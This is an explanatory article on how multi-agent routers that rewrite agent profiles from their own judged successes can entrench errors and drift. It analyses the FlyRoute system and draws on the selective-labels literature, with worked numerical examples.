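# Feedback loops in systems that rebuild agent profiles from their own filtered outputs

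## How a system comes to write its own agent profiles

A multi-agent system divides work among several AI agents, each a language model with its own instructions and tools. One agent might search a company's documents while another writes and runs code. A component called the router decides which agent or agents receive each task. The router usually cannot inspect the agents' internals, so it relies on a profile of each one. A profile is the system's stored account of what an agent can do, in the form of text, examples or scores.

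People usually write agent profiles, but some newer systems generate them from records of the agents' past work. The router assigns tasks to agents, their work produces records, and the system uses those records to rewrite the profiles that the router reads next. Most of the benefits and dangers of this feedback loop arise because the router's choices determine which records exist.

A web-hosting company's support desk might have four agents that answer customers: Billing, Domains, Email and Databases. A router reads each message and forwards it to an agent, and a judge, which is another language model, grades the answers. On opening day, an engineer writes a one-line description of each agent. The Email agent's description is "Mailbox settings, passwords and spam filters."

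### Why hand-written profiles go stale

Real products already rely on such descriptions. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, a main model uses each subagent's written description to decide when to give it a side task. Google Cloud's *AgentCard*, a format for presenting an agent to other software, requires a name, a description, a version, a list of skills and the interfaces for reaching the agent. Such cards have no field for how often the agent succeeds, what evidence supports its claims or when those claims expire, as Mittal (2026) points out in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, so a reliable agent and an overconfident one can publish the same card.

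Even an honest description of an agent goes out of date, because the agent's behaviour depends on its instructions, tools and underlying model, and developers keep changing all three after launch. Li, Zhou and Wu (2026), who describe in *FlyRoute* a router that learns profiles from its own traffic, add that developers often cannot describe an agent precisely even at the start, or pick examples that mark the limits of its competence. Suppose the support desk's Email agent gains a tool in March for reading domain records, the settings that direct a domain's mail to the right server. It can now fix problems that it couldn't fix in February, but nobody updates its description.

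Sometimes an agent's model changes without anyone editing the agent. A Claude Code developer can assign a model by an alias such as "opus", and by default the subagent runs on whichever version the alias points to. When the alias moves to a new version, the subagent's description stays the same.

There is little evidence on how much a change of model matters. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three downloadable models the same persona, memory and rules, then pressed them to break workplace policies in 96 test items, running each item five times. Compliance differed by 3.3 percentage points between GLM and Gemma and by 2.5 points between Gemma and DeepSeek, with no clear difference between GLM and DeepSeek. These effects are small, and the test covered rule-following rather than skill at a job. But every model in every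 run had stated a strong commitment to the rules before the pressure began, so an operator who checked the new model only by asking it would not have found the difference.

The larger numbers on how often descriptions are wrong come from tools rather than agents. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 19,200 tool descriptions with the code behind them. The tools came from 2,214 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for language models to find and call tools. A checker built on a language model flagged 9.93% of the descriptions, most often for overstating what the code does. Some of these mismatches arose because the code changed without the description being updated, but others came from careless or deliberately misleading writing, so the figure does not measure staleness alone.

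A description can also be too vague to use for routing. In *SW-$A^2$-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems turn existing software into agents, one agent's overly broad card overshadowed a more specialised agent. Two other agents, built from the packages chemlib and chemformula, had the same profile, "Generic software agent".

### Why designers turn to deployment records

Putting a more capable model inside the router does not solve this, because the router lacks information. In *Agent-as-a-Router*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to choose among eight models for each of 2,919 coding tasks. Given only the task, the router averaged 41.41%. A description of the task's category did not help (41.18%), but figures on how each model had performed in each category raised the score to 47.74%. Choosing the best model for every task would have scored 57.00%. General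 reputation would have been a poor substitute for those figures, because Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average of the eight but scored 25.4% on algorithm design, where GLM-5 scored 47.2%.

Zhou and colleagues took such figures from a separate set of 7,080 tasks that all eight models had attempted, which is thorough but requires a lot of testing. *Competence-Aware Orchestration for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) requires less. It gives every model the same 48 test questions, twelve in each of four domains, ordered from easy to hard, and records the passes and failures in a grid. The grid describes the underlying model, though, so it would not reflect the Email agent's new tool. *SkillOrchestra* (2026) starts from trial runs that deliberately vary which agent handles a given query, and its profiles count failures as well as successes.

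Methods like these try every candidate, but they also use computing time on work that no customer asked for, and their results start to go out of date as soon as someone changes an agent. Mittal makes the same complaint about testing in general, that it is expensive to do well and doesn't show the buyer how the product will perform in the future.

Deployment records look better on both counts. The support desk already pays for the answers, and the questions come from real customers. New records arrive every day, so a change in the Email agent should show up in them without anyone announcing it, provided the agent gets the relevant questions.

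### Once round the loop

A customer writes that invoices stopped arriving by email after a domain move. The message could go to Billing, Email or Domains. The router compares it with the four profiles and picks Domains, which explains how to correct the domain's mail settings.

The judge then reads the question and the answer and gives a grade. This step is the quality gate, which decides whether an output counts as a success. The answer passes, so the system adds the question and answer to the Domains agent's success store, the collection of task and output pairs that have passed the gate for that agent. If the answer had failed, a store of this kind would not have kept the pair.

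Once enough new entries have built up, a language model reads a batch of them alongside the old description and writes a new one. This step is called distillation, a word that often means training a small model on a large model's outputs, but no training takes place here. A summary is useful because the router must read every profile each time it makes a decision, and space is limited. Claude Code, for instance, shows a warning when the combined descriptions of a user's subagents exceed 15,000 tokens (word fragments).

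The Domains agent's new description reads "Domain transfers, name servers and mail problems after a move." The next morning, another customer reports missing mail after a move. The new description fits this message better than the old one did, and the router sends the message to Domains.

A little notation makes the circle easier to follow. For one kind of task, such as missing mail after a domain move, let $p_i$ be the probability that the router chooses agent $i$. This is the agent's propensity. Let $\mu_i$ be the agent's true success rate, the share of such tasks it would solve if it received all of them. Let $n_i$ be the number of successes in its store. If $T$ tasks of this kind arrive while $p_i$ stays fixed, and the gate makes no mistakes, then $n_i$ grows on average by

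$$T \times p_i \times \mu_i .$$

Suppose 100 such messages arrive. Domains receives 90 and solves 70% of those, so its store gains about 63 entries. Email receives only 10 and, with its new tool, solves 90% of those, so its store gains about 9. Email is the better agent for these messages but ends up with a seventh as many successes on file. The router observes only the entries in the store, not $\mu_i$, and the number of entries depends partly on $p_i$, which the router itself sets.

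The simplest way to set $p_i$ is greedy routing, which always chooses the agent that looks best on current evidence, so $p_i$ is 1 for that agent and 0 for the rest. The alternative is to include some exploration, sometimes giving a task to an agent to learn about it even though another currently looks better. Exploration keeps $p_i$ above zero for agents with weak profiles, but some customers may receive worse answers as a result.

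Exploration is useful because the system sees the result only for the agent it chose. When the invoice message goes to Domains, nobody learns what Email would have answered. This is called partial feedback, or bandit feedback, after the gambler at a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") who sees the payout only of the machine she plays. *RouterWorld* (Li, Emelin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for routers, points out that most earlier research assumed every model's result on every query was available for training. An operator could get all those results only by running every model on every request.

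Partial feedback can cause selection bias, the error that arises when the recorded cases are not a fair sample of all cases. The Domains store holds only messages that the router classified as domain problems and that Domains then answered well. It is therefore a poor guide to how Domains would perform on all the desk's messages, and it contains no information about Email.

### Entrenchment and drift

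Profiles in such a loop can go wrong in two ways that call for different repairs.

Entrenchment occurs when a profile error persists because the loop no longer collects the evidence that would correct it. Suppose the support desk routes greedily, and the Email agent's description still covers only mailboxes, passwords and spam. Every message about missing mail after a domain move then goes to the Domains agent. The Email agent would solve nine in ten of these messages, but it receives none, so its store gains no entries about them and the next rewrite has nothing to add. The description can remain unchanged and wrong for as long as the router stays greedy.

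Drift is the gradual movement of a profile away from what the agent can do, as the system repeatedly rewrites it. The Billing agent starts with "Invoices, payments and refunds." After a summer full of refund requests, a rewrite produces "Refunds and payment disputes." The next rewrite starts from that text and produces "Specialist in payment disputes, including bank chargebacks." Billing still handles invoices as well as it ever did and has never settled a chargeback, so the summaries moved away from the evidence even though new evidence kept arriving.

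More traffic of the same kind would not help the Email agent, because none of it reaches Email. Somebody has to send the agent different tasks. Useful records already exist for Billing, so the repair is to check its description against them. The two faults can also reinforce each other. Once drift has dropped invoices from the Billing profile, invoice questions may go elsewhere, and entrenchment then keeps invoices out of the profile.

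Papers use "drift" differently. Mittal uses it for staleness, where an agent's reliability changes, typically after a model update, but its advertisement does not. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, make a distinction closer to the one above, between calibration drift, in which a router's predicted success rates diverge from the real ones, and the bias a router creates for itself when its past decisions become its training data.

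Across the whole desk, the corresponding worry is runaway specialisation, in which work concentrates on some agents more than real differences in ability justify. A lopsided distribution of work does not prove this by itself, since the Databases agent should receive nearly all the database questions. An example of runaway specialisation would be the Domains agent receiving nearly all the missing-mail questions when the Email agent would handle them better.

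### What designers hope for, and what can go wrong

Designers build the loop because they expect it to improve itself. Better profiles should improve routing, which should improve answers, which should in turn make the profiles more accurate. Li and colleagues use the phrase "self-reinforcing cycle" favourably to describe FlyRoute. There is evidence that live records can help. Zhou and colleagues' full router, which stores the result of each choice and looks up similar past cases, scored 49.98% on the same coding tasks, against 47.50% for a fixed table of the best model per category. But it had advantages that the support desk lacks. It began with the statistics from the 7,080 tasks, its memory kept failures as well as successes, and it could test much of the code by running it. Two simpler routers that also learned from live results scored 46.84% and 46.48%, below the fixed table.

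The same loop can reinforce mistakes. In one RouterWorld test, routers learned over five rounds from the outcomes of their own choices, and most of them barely improved. Li and colleagues attribute this to the routers training on their own past decisions, which strengthens their initial blind spots. A router trained by trial and error did better, rising from 0.294 to 0.320 on a score that combines correctness with speed. None of these routers used written profiles, so the result is evidence about the loop's structure but not about how text summaries behave inside it.

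Overrating an agent is easier to detect than underrating one. If the router overrates Domains, Domains keeps receiving tasks, and its failures can be counted. If the router underrates Email, no failure reveals the error. Customers get tolerable answers from Domains instead, and the judge passes most of them, so the desk appears to be working well.

This problem appeared in other fields before it appeared in multi-agent systems. A recommender system learns from clicks on the items it showed, and predictive policing software can learn from incidents that officers recorded in districts where the software sent them. Researchers in both fields have studied how an early imbalance in such data can grow.

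## FlyRoute, a router that learns profiles from its own traffic

FlyRoute runs on much the same loop as the invented support desk. Li and colleagues at Huawei published it in May 2026 and tested it on questions from a real developer-support service with four agents. Cloud Services covers rented computing and storage; AI Accelerator covers Huawei's AI chips and their software; Server Hardware covers its server processors and their operating system; and Mobile OS covers app development for HarmonyOS. The paper gives the formulas, settings and prompts, so a reader can work out how the loop would behave in cases the experiments didn't cover.

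### What a profile contains

An agent joins FlyRoute with a name, a rough description from its developer and a handful of example questions. The developer's text becomes the seed description in the agent's profile, and the example questions go straight into its success store. The third part of the profile is a learned description, which is empty until a language model writes it.

A router built on the language model Qwen3-8B picks one agent for each question. During training, the system tries up to two more agents as probes to see how well they would do. Qwen3-8B also judges the answers, scoring each from 0 to 1. If an answer scores at least 0.7, the system adds it to that agent's store, along with the question and the score. It records nothing in the profile for answers that score lower.

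The judge has no reference answer to compare with. In its prompt, a score of 0.7 means slightly better than barely usable, and refusals and empty replies can score at most 0.35. The prompt may also include the name of the agent that wrote the answer and a question about whether the text reads like plausible guidance for that agent's domain, which could raise the score of a wrong answer that uses the right vocabulary.

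After every 20 new entries, Qwen3-8B rewrites the agent's learned description in up to 500 Chinese characters. It reads the seed description, the previous learned description and at most 30 recent questions from the store, without their answers. Li and colleagues instruct it not to invent abilities and to follow the newest evidence where that conflicts with the old wording. Successes older than the last 30 can influence the new text only through the previous learned description, and mistakes in that description can also carry over.

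For example, the rewriting made the Server Hardware agent's description far longer. The developer's version is a short list of product names plus "acceleration libraries" and "storage". The learned version covers compiler tuning, memory management and file permissions, and names particular jobs the agent has done, such as setting up a Jenkins cluster (Jenkins automates software builds) and troubleshooting OpenStack, a platform for running clouds. This gives a router much more to work with, although some of it now sounds like work for the Cloud Services agent.

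For each new question, the router reads every agent's learned description, or the seed description if the agent has no learned one yet. It also reads up to 20 past questions from each agent's store that are most similar to the new one. FlyRoute measures similarity with BM25, a standard search formula that scores a text by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 ignores meaning, so "mail missing after a domain move" and "inbox empty since we switched DNS" would count as unrelated.

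The router's prompt also keeps the developers' four original descriptions as fixed text, so a bad rewrite never becomes the router's only description of an agent. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes FlyRoute's results a weaker guide to systems that overwrite the original description.

### How FlyRoute chooses which agents to probe

To choose its probes, FlyRoute gives each agent that the router passed over an exploration score. The score starts from a measure of how little the system knows about the agent:

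$$U = \frac{1}{1+n^{\alpha}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of entries in the agent's success store, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly $U$ falls as the store grows. The next ingredient is $R$, the BM25 similarity between the new question and the questions in that agent's store, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The full score is

$$U \times R \times \bigl(1+\beta(1-R)\bigr).$$

Li and colleagues call the bracketed expression novelty. It gives extra credit to questions that match the store less closely, on the reasoning that a near-duplicate of a stored question would teach the system little. They set both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.5, and an agent normally needs a score of at least 0.06 to receive a probe.

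With those settings, a new agent with five seed questions has a $U$ of $1/(1+\sqrt{5})$, or 0.31. After 100 successes, its $U$ is 0.09. For a perfect match, $R$ is 1 and the bracket equals 1, so the score equals $U$. After about 245 successes, $U$ drops below the threshold of 0.06, and even a perfectly matched question can no longer reach the threshold for that agent.

| Successes in store | $U$ | Similarity $R$ needed to reach 0.06 |
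|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| 245 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

Probing continues past that point because the system falls back on the two highest-scoring agents when none reaches 0.06. Oddly, this means it sends two probes when no agent passes the threshold but only one when exactly one agent does. An appendix instead describes the fallback as applying when "too few" agents pass, in which case there might always be two probes. Cloud Services alone has 3,631 questions in the training data, so its store could pass 245 early on, and the fallback may have mattered more than the threshold for much of the run.

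Li and colleagues also treat a profile as "well explored" once it has more than 10 successes, but they don't explain how the router uses that label. If the label stops further probes, an agent with five seeds would no longer be probed after only six more successes, and the arithmetic in the table would hardly matter.

### Where the exploration score misleads

$U$ is supposed to measure uncertainty, but it counts only successes. Suppose the support desk adds a fifth agent, Security, with five seed questions, and it fails all 40 probes it receives. Its store still holds five entries, so its $U$ is still 0.31. Despite this strong evidence that Security performs poorly, FlyRoute's formula would keep recommending it for probes whenever a question resembled its seeds.

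Keeping a count of failures would fix this. *CADMAS-CTX* (Qiao, 2026) describes a system that tallies successes and failures separately for each agent, skill and type of task. If Security starts from a neutral record of one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, adding its five successes and 40 failures gives an estimated success rate of 6 in 47, or 13%. An agent with five successes and no failures would get 6 in 7, or 86%, whereas FlyRoute gives both agents the same $U$.

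Qiao then subtracts half a standard deviation from each estimate, so that a few lucky results don't win an agent much work. This steers tasks away from little-known agents, whereas FlyRoute steers some towards them. A designer who borrowed the tally of failures would still need a way to get unfamiliar agents tried.

$U$ also fails to distinguish between kinds of task, because it covers the whole agent. If the support desk's Email agent has 100 successes with passwords and spam, it counts as thoroughly explored even for missing mail after a domain move, which it has never tried. The term $R$ makes this problem worse instead of correcting it, because the system computes $R$ from the agent's own store, so exploration favours questions like those the agent has already answered. An agent that gains a new tool has no stored questions about the new ability, so it scores poorly on the questions that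 would reveal it.

Take the customer whose invoices stopped arriving by email after a domain move. The router picks Domains, and the system scores the other three agents for probes. Say that Email, with its 100 successes, has a similarity of 0.2. Its exploration score is

$$0.09 \times 0.2 \times 1.4 \approx 0.025 .$$

Billing has only 25 successes, and its store is full of questions containing the word "invoices", so say that its similarity is 0.3. Its score is

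$$0.17 \times 0.3 \times 1.35 \approx 0.07 .$$

Databases shares no words with the question and scores 0. Billing passes the threshold, so FlyRoute doesn't use the fallback, and under the main version of the rule it probes only Billing. Email, the agent with the new tool, isn't probed. An agent with a similarity of 0 always scores 0, even when $U$ is at its maximum, 1, so FlyRoute depends heavily on those first five seed questions.

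The novelty factor is too weak to offset the score's preference for similar questions. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the part of the score that depends on $R$ is $1.5R - 0.5R^2$, which increases as $R$ goes from 0 to 1. A question with a similarity of 0.5 gets 0.625 and a perfect match gets 1, so for any one agent the closer question always scores higher. The score would peak before a perfect match only if $\beta$ were above 1.

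The novelty factor can still change which agent gets a probe. For example, without it, an agent with 16 successes and a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.18, while one with five successes and a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.15. With it, the second agent leads by 0.193 to 0.189. FlyRoute therefore slightly favours unfamiliar agents when scores are close, but it has no mechanism for finding questions outside an agent's recorded range.

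### What the experiment found

Li and colleagues had 7,211 training questions and 1,298 test questions, each labelled with the one agent that should handle it. They fed the training questions through the loop in chronological order and paused at intervals to measure how often the router picked the labelled agent on the test set. They report that neither the router nor the judge saw the labels.

| Stage | Overall | Cloud Services | AI Accelerator | Server Hardware | Mobile OS |
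|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static descriptions only | 72.57% | 93.61% | 62.33% | 37.41% | 77.45% |
| Five seed questions per agent | 78.04% | 82.30% | 78.42% | 69.05% | 77.45% |
| After 500 questions | 84.05% | 93.61% | 83.56% | 64.63% | 84.31% |
| After 1,000 | 85.13% | 92.79% | 85.62% | 68.71% | 85.29% |
| After 2,000 | 85.75% | 91.80% | 86.64% | 72.11% | 86.27% |
| After 4,000 | 88.44% | 93.77% | 86.99% | 78.57% | 89.22% |
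| After 7,211 | 89.83% | 94.26% | 88.70% | 81.29% | 91.18% |

The router's score rose from 72.57% to 89.83%. Its underlying model stayed the same throughout, so the improvement came from the text it was given to read. A router that sent every question to Cloud Services would have scored 47%, the share of test questions that belong there.

It is harder to tell which part of the loop caused the improvement. Li and colleagues removed or replaced one component at a time and reran the whole stream. On a test this small, differences in percentage points can seem more important than they are, so the last column converts them into numbers of questions.

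| Version, after 7,211 questions | Accuracy | Fewer correct than full FlyRoute |
|---|---|---|
| Full FlyRoute | 89.83% | – |
| No rewritten descriptions | 89.29% | 7 |
| No novelty factor | 89.06% | 10 |
| No exploration | 88.52% | 17 |
| Occasional random exploration | 88.52% | 17 |
| No judge, every answer accepted | 88.44% | 18 |
| Random broadcast to agents | 88.06% | 23 |

An accuracy near 89% on 1,298 questions has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. Comparisons between versions are somewhat more precise because all of them were tested on the same questions, but a gap of seven or ten questions is still weak evidence that a component matters.

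Exploration helped most at the start. After 500 questions, FlyRoute scored 84.05% and the version without exploration scored 81.05%, a difference of 39 test questions. By the end, the difference had shrunk to 17 questions, ten of them about Server Hardware. Greedy routing without exploration raised accuracy from 78.04% to 88.52%, almost nine-tenths of FlyRoute's total improvement.

That is reassuring about entrenchment, but only for systems like this one. The four product lines have distinctive vocabularies, and the developers' descriptions always stay in the prompt. Even a greedy router could therefore send each agent plenty of questions in its own area, and no agent went long without them. No agent in the Huawei test was in the position of the support desk's Email agent, which never received the questions it had become good at.

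Without the judge, a question enters the store of every agent that answered it. That can mean three stores, though at most one of those agents matches the label. Surprisingly, the router picked the labelled agent for only 18 fewer questions. Accuracy on AI Accelerator even rose, from 88.70% to 91.44%, while Cloud Services fell from 94.26% to 91.15%. The judge may already have been accepting most answers, so that removing it changed little. Or misfiled questions may do little harm as long as the right agent's store also contains close matches. Either way, the score for picking the labelled agent isn't a sensitive test of whether the judge grades well.

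The rewritten descriptions contributed the least. Li and colleagues caution against concluding that they are unnecessary, and point to Mobile OS, where accuracy fell by 3.93 percentage points without them, a difference of four questions out of 102. Their other explanation, that similar past questions already provide most of the information once the stores are large, is more convincing. On this evidence, FlyRoute improved mainly by collecting examples, and its summaries of those examples remain largely untested.

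### Why Server Hardware got worse before it got better

Overall accuracy rose by six percentage points over the first 500 questions, but accuracy on Server Hardware fell from 69.05% to 64.63%, or from 203 correct test answers to 190. Cloud Services rose from 502 correct answers to 571, accounting for 69 of the net gain of 78, so an operator watching only the overall score would have missed the loss in Server Hardware. Server Hardware was still slightly below its starting point after 1,000 questions and passed it by 2,000.

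One explanation is that the largest domain crowded out a smaller one. Cloud Services has half the training questions, and Server Hardware has about one in seven. The router reads at most 20 past questions from each agent, which keeps Cloud Services from filling the prompt, but the best 20 matches from a store of several hundred will usually be closer to a new question than the best 20 from a few dozen. The two agents also overlap, since both descriptions mention storage.

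Language models may add to the effect if they lean towards whichever answer is most common among the examples in their prompts. Cloud Services would then gain early on, when some stores have reached 20 entries and others haven't. The evidence for such a lean is indirect. In *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary prompting with a separate statistical predictor, using the same lopsided sets of past cases for both. The predictor did 14.51 percentage points better on a measure that gives rare and common answers equal weight. A lean towards the common answer would help to explain that gap, but the predictor may instead have made better use of the evidence. Three of the four models tested also did worse with past cases in the prompt than without them, and all three were small models, like Qwen3-8B.

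Before the loop began, with static descriptions alone, the router got 93.61% of Cloud Services questions right but only 37.41% of Server Hardware questions, as one would expect if it treated Cloud Services as the default. Adding five seed questions per agent corrected much of this imbalance but somewhat reduced accuracy on Cloud Services. After 500 questions, accuracy on Cloud Services was back at exactly 93.61%, and Server Hardware had lost some of its gains.

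None of this proves crowding out. Li and colleagues report accuracy for each domain but not where the misrouted questions went, so the lost Server Hardware questions could have gone to AI Accelerator instead. The earliest hardware questions in the stream may have been unusual, and the first rewrites of the description may have followed them too closely. A fall of 13 questions out of 294 could also be partly chance. A table showing which agent received each misrouted question at each checkpoint would resolve most of these uncertainties.

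### How far the results carry

Routing among four agents with separate product lines is easy. In *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, Gillespie and Perry (2026) studied a workplace assistant with 110 agents, many of which do similar jobs, such as Gmail and Outlook or Jira and Asana. They measured routing with F1, a score that drops when a router picks wrong tools or misses right ones. As the catalogue grew from 10 agents to 110, F1 fell by 16 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. General-purpose agents received many requests that belonged to specialists, and these made up 19% of one model's choices.

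Two of Gillespie and Perry's findings bear directly on FlyRoute's design. First, using BM25 to shortlist agents before the router chose gave a lower F1 than using no shortlist (32.8% against 42.1%), because the agents share so much vocabulary. A shortlist based on embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as numbers, reached 52.5%. FlyRoute doesn't shortlist, so its router always sees all four agents, but its exploration score depends entirely on BM25. Second, giving the router richer descriptions with examples and tags added only 4.2 percentage points at 110 agents when it was choosing among agents, and less than one when it was choosing among individual tools. The comparison with FlyRoute is loose because those descriptions didn't come from a success store, but it is a reason not to expect FlyRoute's gains everywhere.

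The small number of agents also reduces the problem of partial feedback. Each training question goes to one chosen agent and up to two probes, so as many as three of the four agents could answer it. In a system of 110 agents, the same rule would leave at least 107 unobserved for each question. Li and colleagues did not measure the expense or delay added by the extra answers, and they list this as a limitation.

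A more awkward gap is that the experiment did not change an agent partway through and measure how quickly its profile caught up, even though FlyRoute was built to keep profiles current as agents change. FlyRoute cannot detect such a change, and $U$ never rises again once successes have accumulated. An agent with 1,000 old successes and a new tool would have a $U$ of 0.03. If an update made an agent worse, its old successes would stay on file, because Li and colleagues leave removing outdated examples to future work.

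Finally, the test measures agreement with a label, and in many services several agents could reasonably take the same question. *TCAndon-Router* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Tencent Cloud, where a complaint about a slow website might concern the delivery network, the public internet connection or the application itself. The router can name several agents, and another model merges their answers. People preferred the merged answers to those of one agent picked at random from the candidates, especially for troubleshooting. The router named 1.37 agents per question on average, so most questions went to one agent.

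Zhao and colleagues checked the answers that customers would read, which the FlyRoute experiment did not do. At the support desk, a test set might label every message about missing mail after a domain move as a Domains question. If a router discovered the Email agent's new skill and sent those messages to that agent, the desk would solve 90% of them instead of 70%, but the router's accuracy on the test would fall.

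## What a record of successes leaves out

Email solves 90% of the missing-mail messages it receives and Domains solves 70%, but nobody at the support desk could calculate these rates from the success stores, which hold successes but not attempts. The stored successes are also not a fair sample, because the system has already selected them more than once.

### Three filters between an agent and its profile

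The first filter is the choice of agent, because an agent that never receives a task leaves no record of it, good or bad. The second is the quality gate, which removes the outputs it grades as failures. The last filter selects which stored examples go into a prompt, because neither the router nor the model that writes the descriptions can process hundreds of entries at a time.

The first two filters set the expected size of an agent's store. As in the missing-mail example, this size is the number of tasks, times the agent's chance of being chosen, times its chance of passing the gate. If the gate made no mistakes, the chance of passing would be the agent's true success rate.

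Suppose 1,000 tasks of one kind arrive. The router sends 900 to agent A, which succeeds on 60% of them, and 100 to agent B, which succeeds on 90%. The stores then hold

$$\text{A: } 1{,}000 \times 0.9 \times 0.6 = 540 \qquad \text{B: } 1{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 90 .$$

A is the worse agent, but it looks much better proven when the two stores are compared. B is one and a half times as likely to succeed on a task, but A gets nine times as many tasks and so records more successes. The stores would hold equal numbers of successes only if B received 400 of the 1,000 tasks. A's 540 successes are also compatible with almost any level of ability, since they could have come from 540 attempts or from 5,400.

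The last filter hides some of this difference in size, because a router like FlyRoute's reads at most 20 past questions from each agent. But the larger store still supplies closer matches, which may be what hurt Server Hardware early in Li and colleagues' test. If one task in 20 concerns mailing lists, A's store holds about 27 such successes and B's holds four or five. For a customer with a mailing-list problem, the router would find 20 close matches from A but only four or five from B, and the rest of B's 20 would be questions on other subjects.

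Traffic also affects how current each description is. FlyRoute rewrites a description after every 20 new successes, so over the 1,000 tasks it would rewrite A's 27 times and B's four times. If an engineer gave both agents a new tool on the same day, B's next rewrite would take about six times as long to arrive as A's.

The record contains only successes, so 20 successes from an agent that fails 40% of the time look just as good as 20 from an agent that fails 10% of the time.

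### Keeping attempts and failures

The simplest repair is to count every attempt.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks received | 900 | 100 |
| Successes | 540 | 90 |
| Failures | 360 | 10 |
| Success rate | 60% | 90% |

Ranking the agents by success rate reverses their order. B's shorter record matters little, because a rate of 90% from 100 tasks has a standard error of three percentage points and the gap between the agents is 30. The system had enough evidence to show that B did better on the tasks it received, but the gate discarded it. Keeping that evidence would have required one extra counter per agent.

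A counter doesn't show which tasks an agent fails at, so the system also has to keep information about the failures themselves. The best evidence on whether this helps comes from research on agent memory, where an agent reads lessons from earlier runs before starting a new task. Some of these memory systems, like a success store, leave out failures. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) points out that Agent Workflow Memory cannot learn from failures, while ReasoningBank draws lessons from both successful and failed runs.

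Lessons from failed runs are useful but carry some risk. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), agents did better on two benchmarks with lessons from failed runs alone than with lessons from successful runs alone, and best with both. However, the simpler of the two memory methods tested, which stored lessons without links to their evidence, had its highest regression rate, just over 9% on each benchmark, when it used only failed runs. A failed run shows that something went wrong, but a model still has to work out what, and it can be mistaken.

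The form of the record also matters. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) found that condensed accounts of past runs worked best when they came only from successes. When the memory held abstract principles instead, failures alone worked best on one of the models tested, DeepSeek-V3.2. A line in a profile such as "often fails when the customer has two mail providers" is closer to a principle than to an account of a run. These results therefore support putting short written limits in profiles and leaving the failed answers out, but only indirectly, because the experiments measured how well an agent did its work, not how well a router chose among agents.

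### Why a success rate can still mislead

Counting attempts works if A and B receive similar tasks, but a router is designed to send them different ones. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) gives the standard example. If a router sends harder queries to a larger model, a simple comparison of the logs can make the larger model look worse just because its queries were harder.

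The totals for A and B could hide exactly this. Suppose someone sorts the same 1,000 tasks into easy and hard:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 288 of 300 (96%) | 252 of 600 (42%) | 540 of 900 (60%) |
| Agent B | 89 of 95 (94%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |

A has the higher success rate on both easy and hard tasks. B's overall rate is higher only because the router gave it almost no hard tasks. If each agent had received all 1,000 tasks and kept the same rates at each difficulty level, A would have solved about 63% and B about 49%. So the success counts favoured A, the overall success rates favoured B, and the rates within each difficulty level favour A again.

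Even this last comparison is unreliable, because B's 20% on hard tasks comes from only five attempts. Two more successes would have put B ahead of A on those tasks. Sorting the records by difficulty shows where there is too little evidence, but it doesn't provide more.

Sorting also requires a record of what made each task hard. Suppose the support desk's router reads a customer's whole email thread and tends to send long, complicated threads to Domains, but the log keeps only the customer's latest message. Domains then gets harder work than Email, and an analyst can't see this from the log.

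### The selective labels problem

Researchers studied this problem in courts before they studied it in routers. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, the court never learns whether that person would have returned for it. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). The "label" is the outcome that a model is trained to predict, and it is selective because an earlier decision determined which cases have one. Judges may also respond to things that are not in the file, such as how a defendant behaves in court. If so, released defendants differ from detained ones in ways that no analysis of the file can correct.

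Medicine has an older version of this problem called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. If doctors give the definitive test only to patients who look ill, nobody learns how many of the others had the disease, and estimates of a screening test's accuracy can be wrong.

In bail decisions, a detained defendant has no outcome at all, whereas in routing, every customer's message gets an answer from some agent. The missing labels are the answers the other agents would have given. At a desk with four agents and no probes, three of every four possible results are missing, and the router's own choices determine which three.

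Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants the most lenient judges released, because those defendants' outcomes are all known. The algorithm under test picks more of this group to detain until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. The analyst then compares how often the remaining defendants and those the stricter judge released failed to appear. The comparison is fair if the judges saw similar cases. The method is hard to apply to a support desk, because a desk usually has one router with one set of habits, and choosing among four agents isn't a matter of leniency.

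Other corrections rely on assumptions that *Causal LLM Routing* (Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, 2025) sets out for logs that record only the chosen model's result. Ignorability requires the log to contain everything that influenced both the choice of model and the result, and the tangled email threads violate it. Support requires every model to have some chance of receiving every kind of query. Greedy routing violates this assumption because the agents it passes over have a propensity, or probability of being chosen, of zero. When both assumptions hold, an analyst can correct the comparison by weighting records by propensity.

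Even a complete log can lack support, meaning it has no examples of some agents handling some kinds of question. The 2018 paper *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often don't work on selective labels, even if the analyst can see everything the decision-makers saw. If the router has never sent Email a question about a domain move, reweighting the existing records can't show how Email would handle one.

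Retraining on the selected cases can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a decision-maker who repeatedly publishes a model, sees outcomes only for the people it accepts, and can then retrain on those outcomes. In one small example, every accepted case turns out well, so the model that best fits the observed data is always the most extreme one allowed, regardless of what would have happened to the people who were rejected. A success store creates the same situation by design, because it contains only successes and therefore nothing that could lower a model's estimate of the agent.

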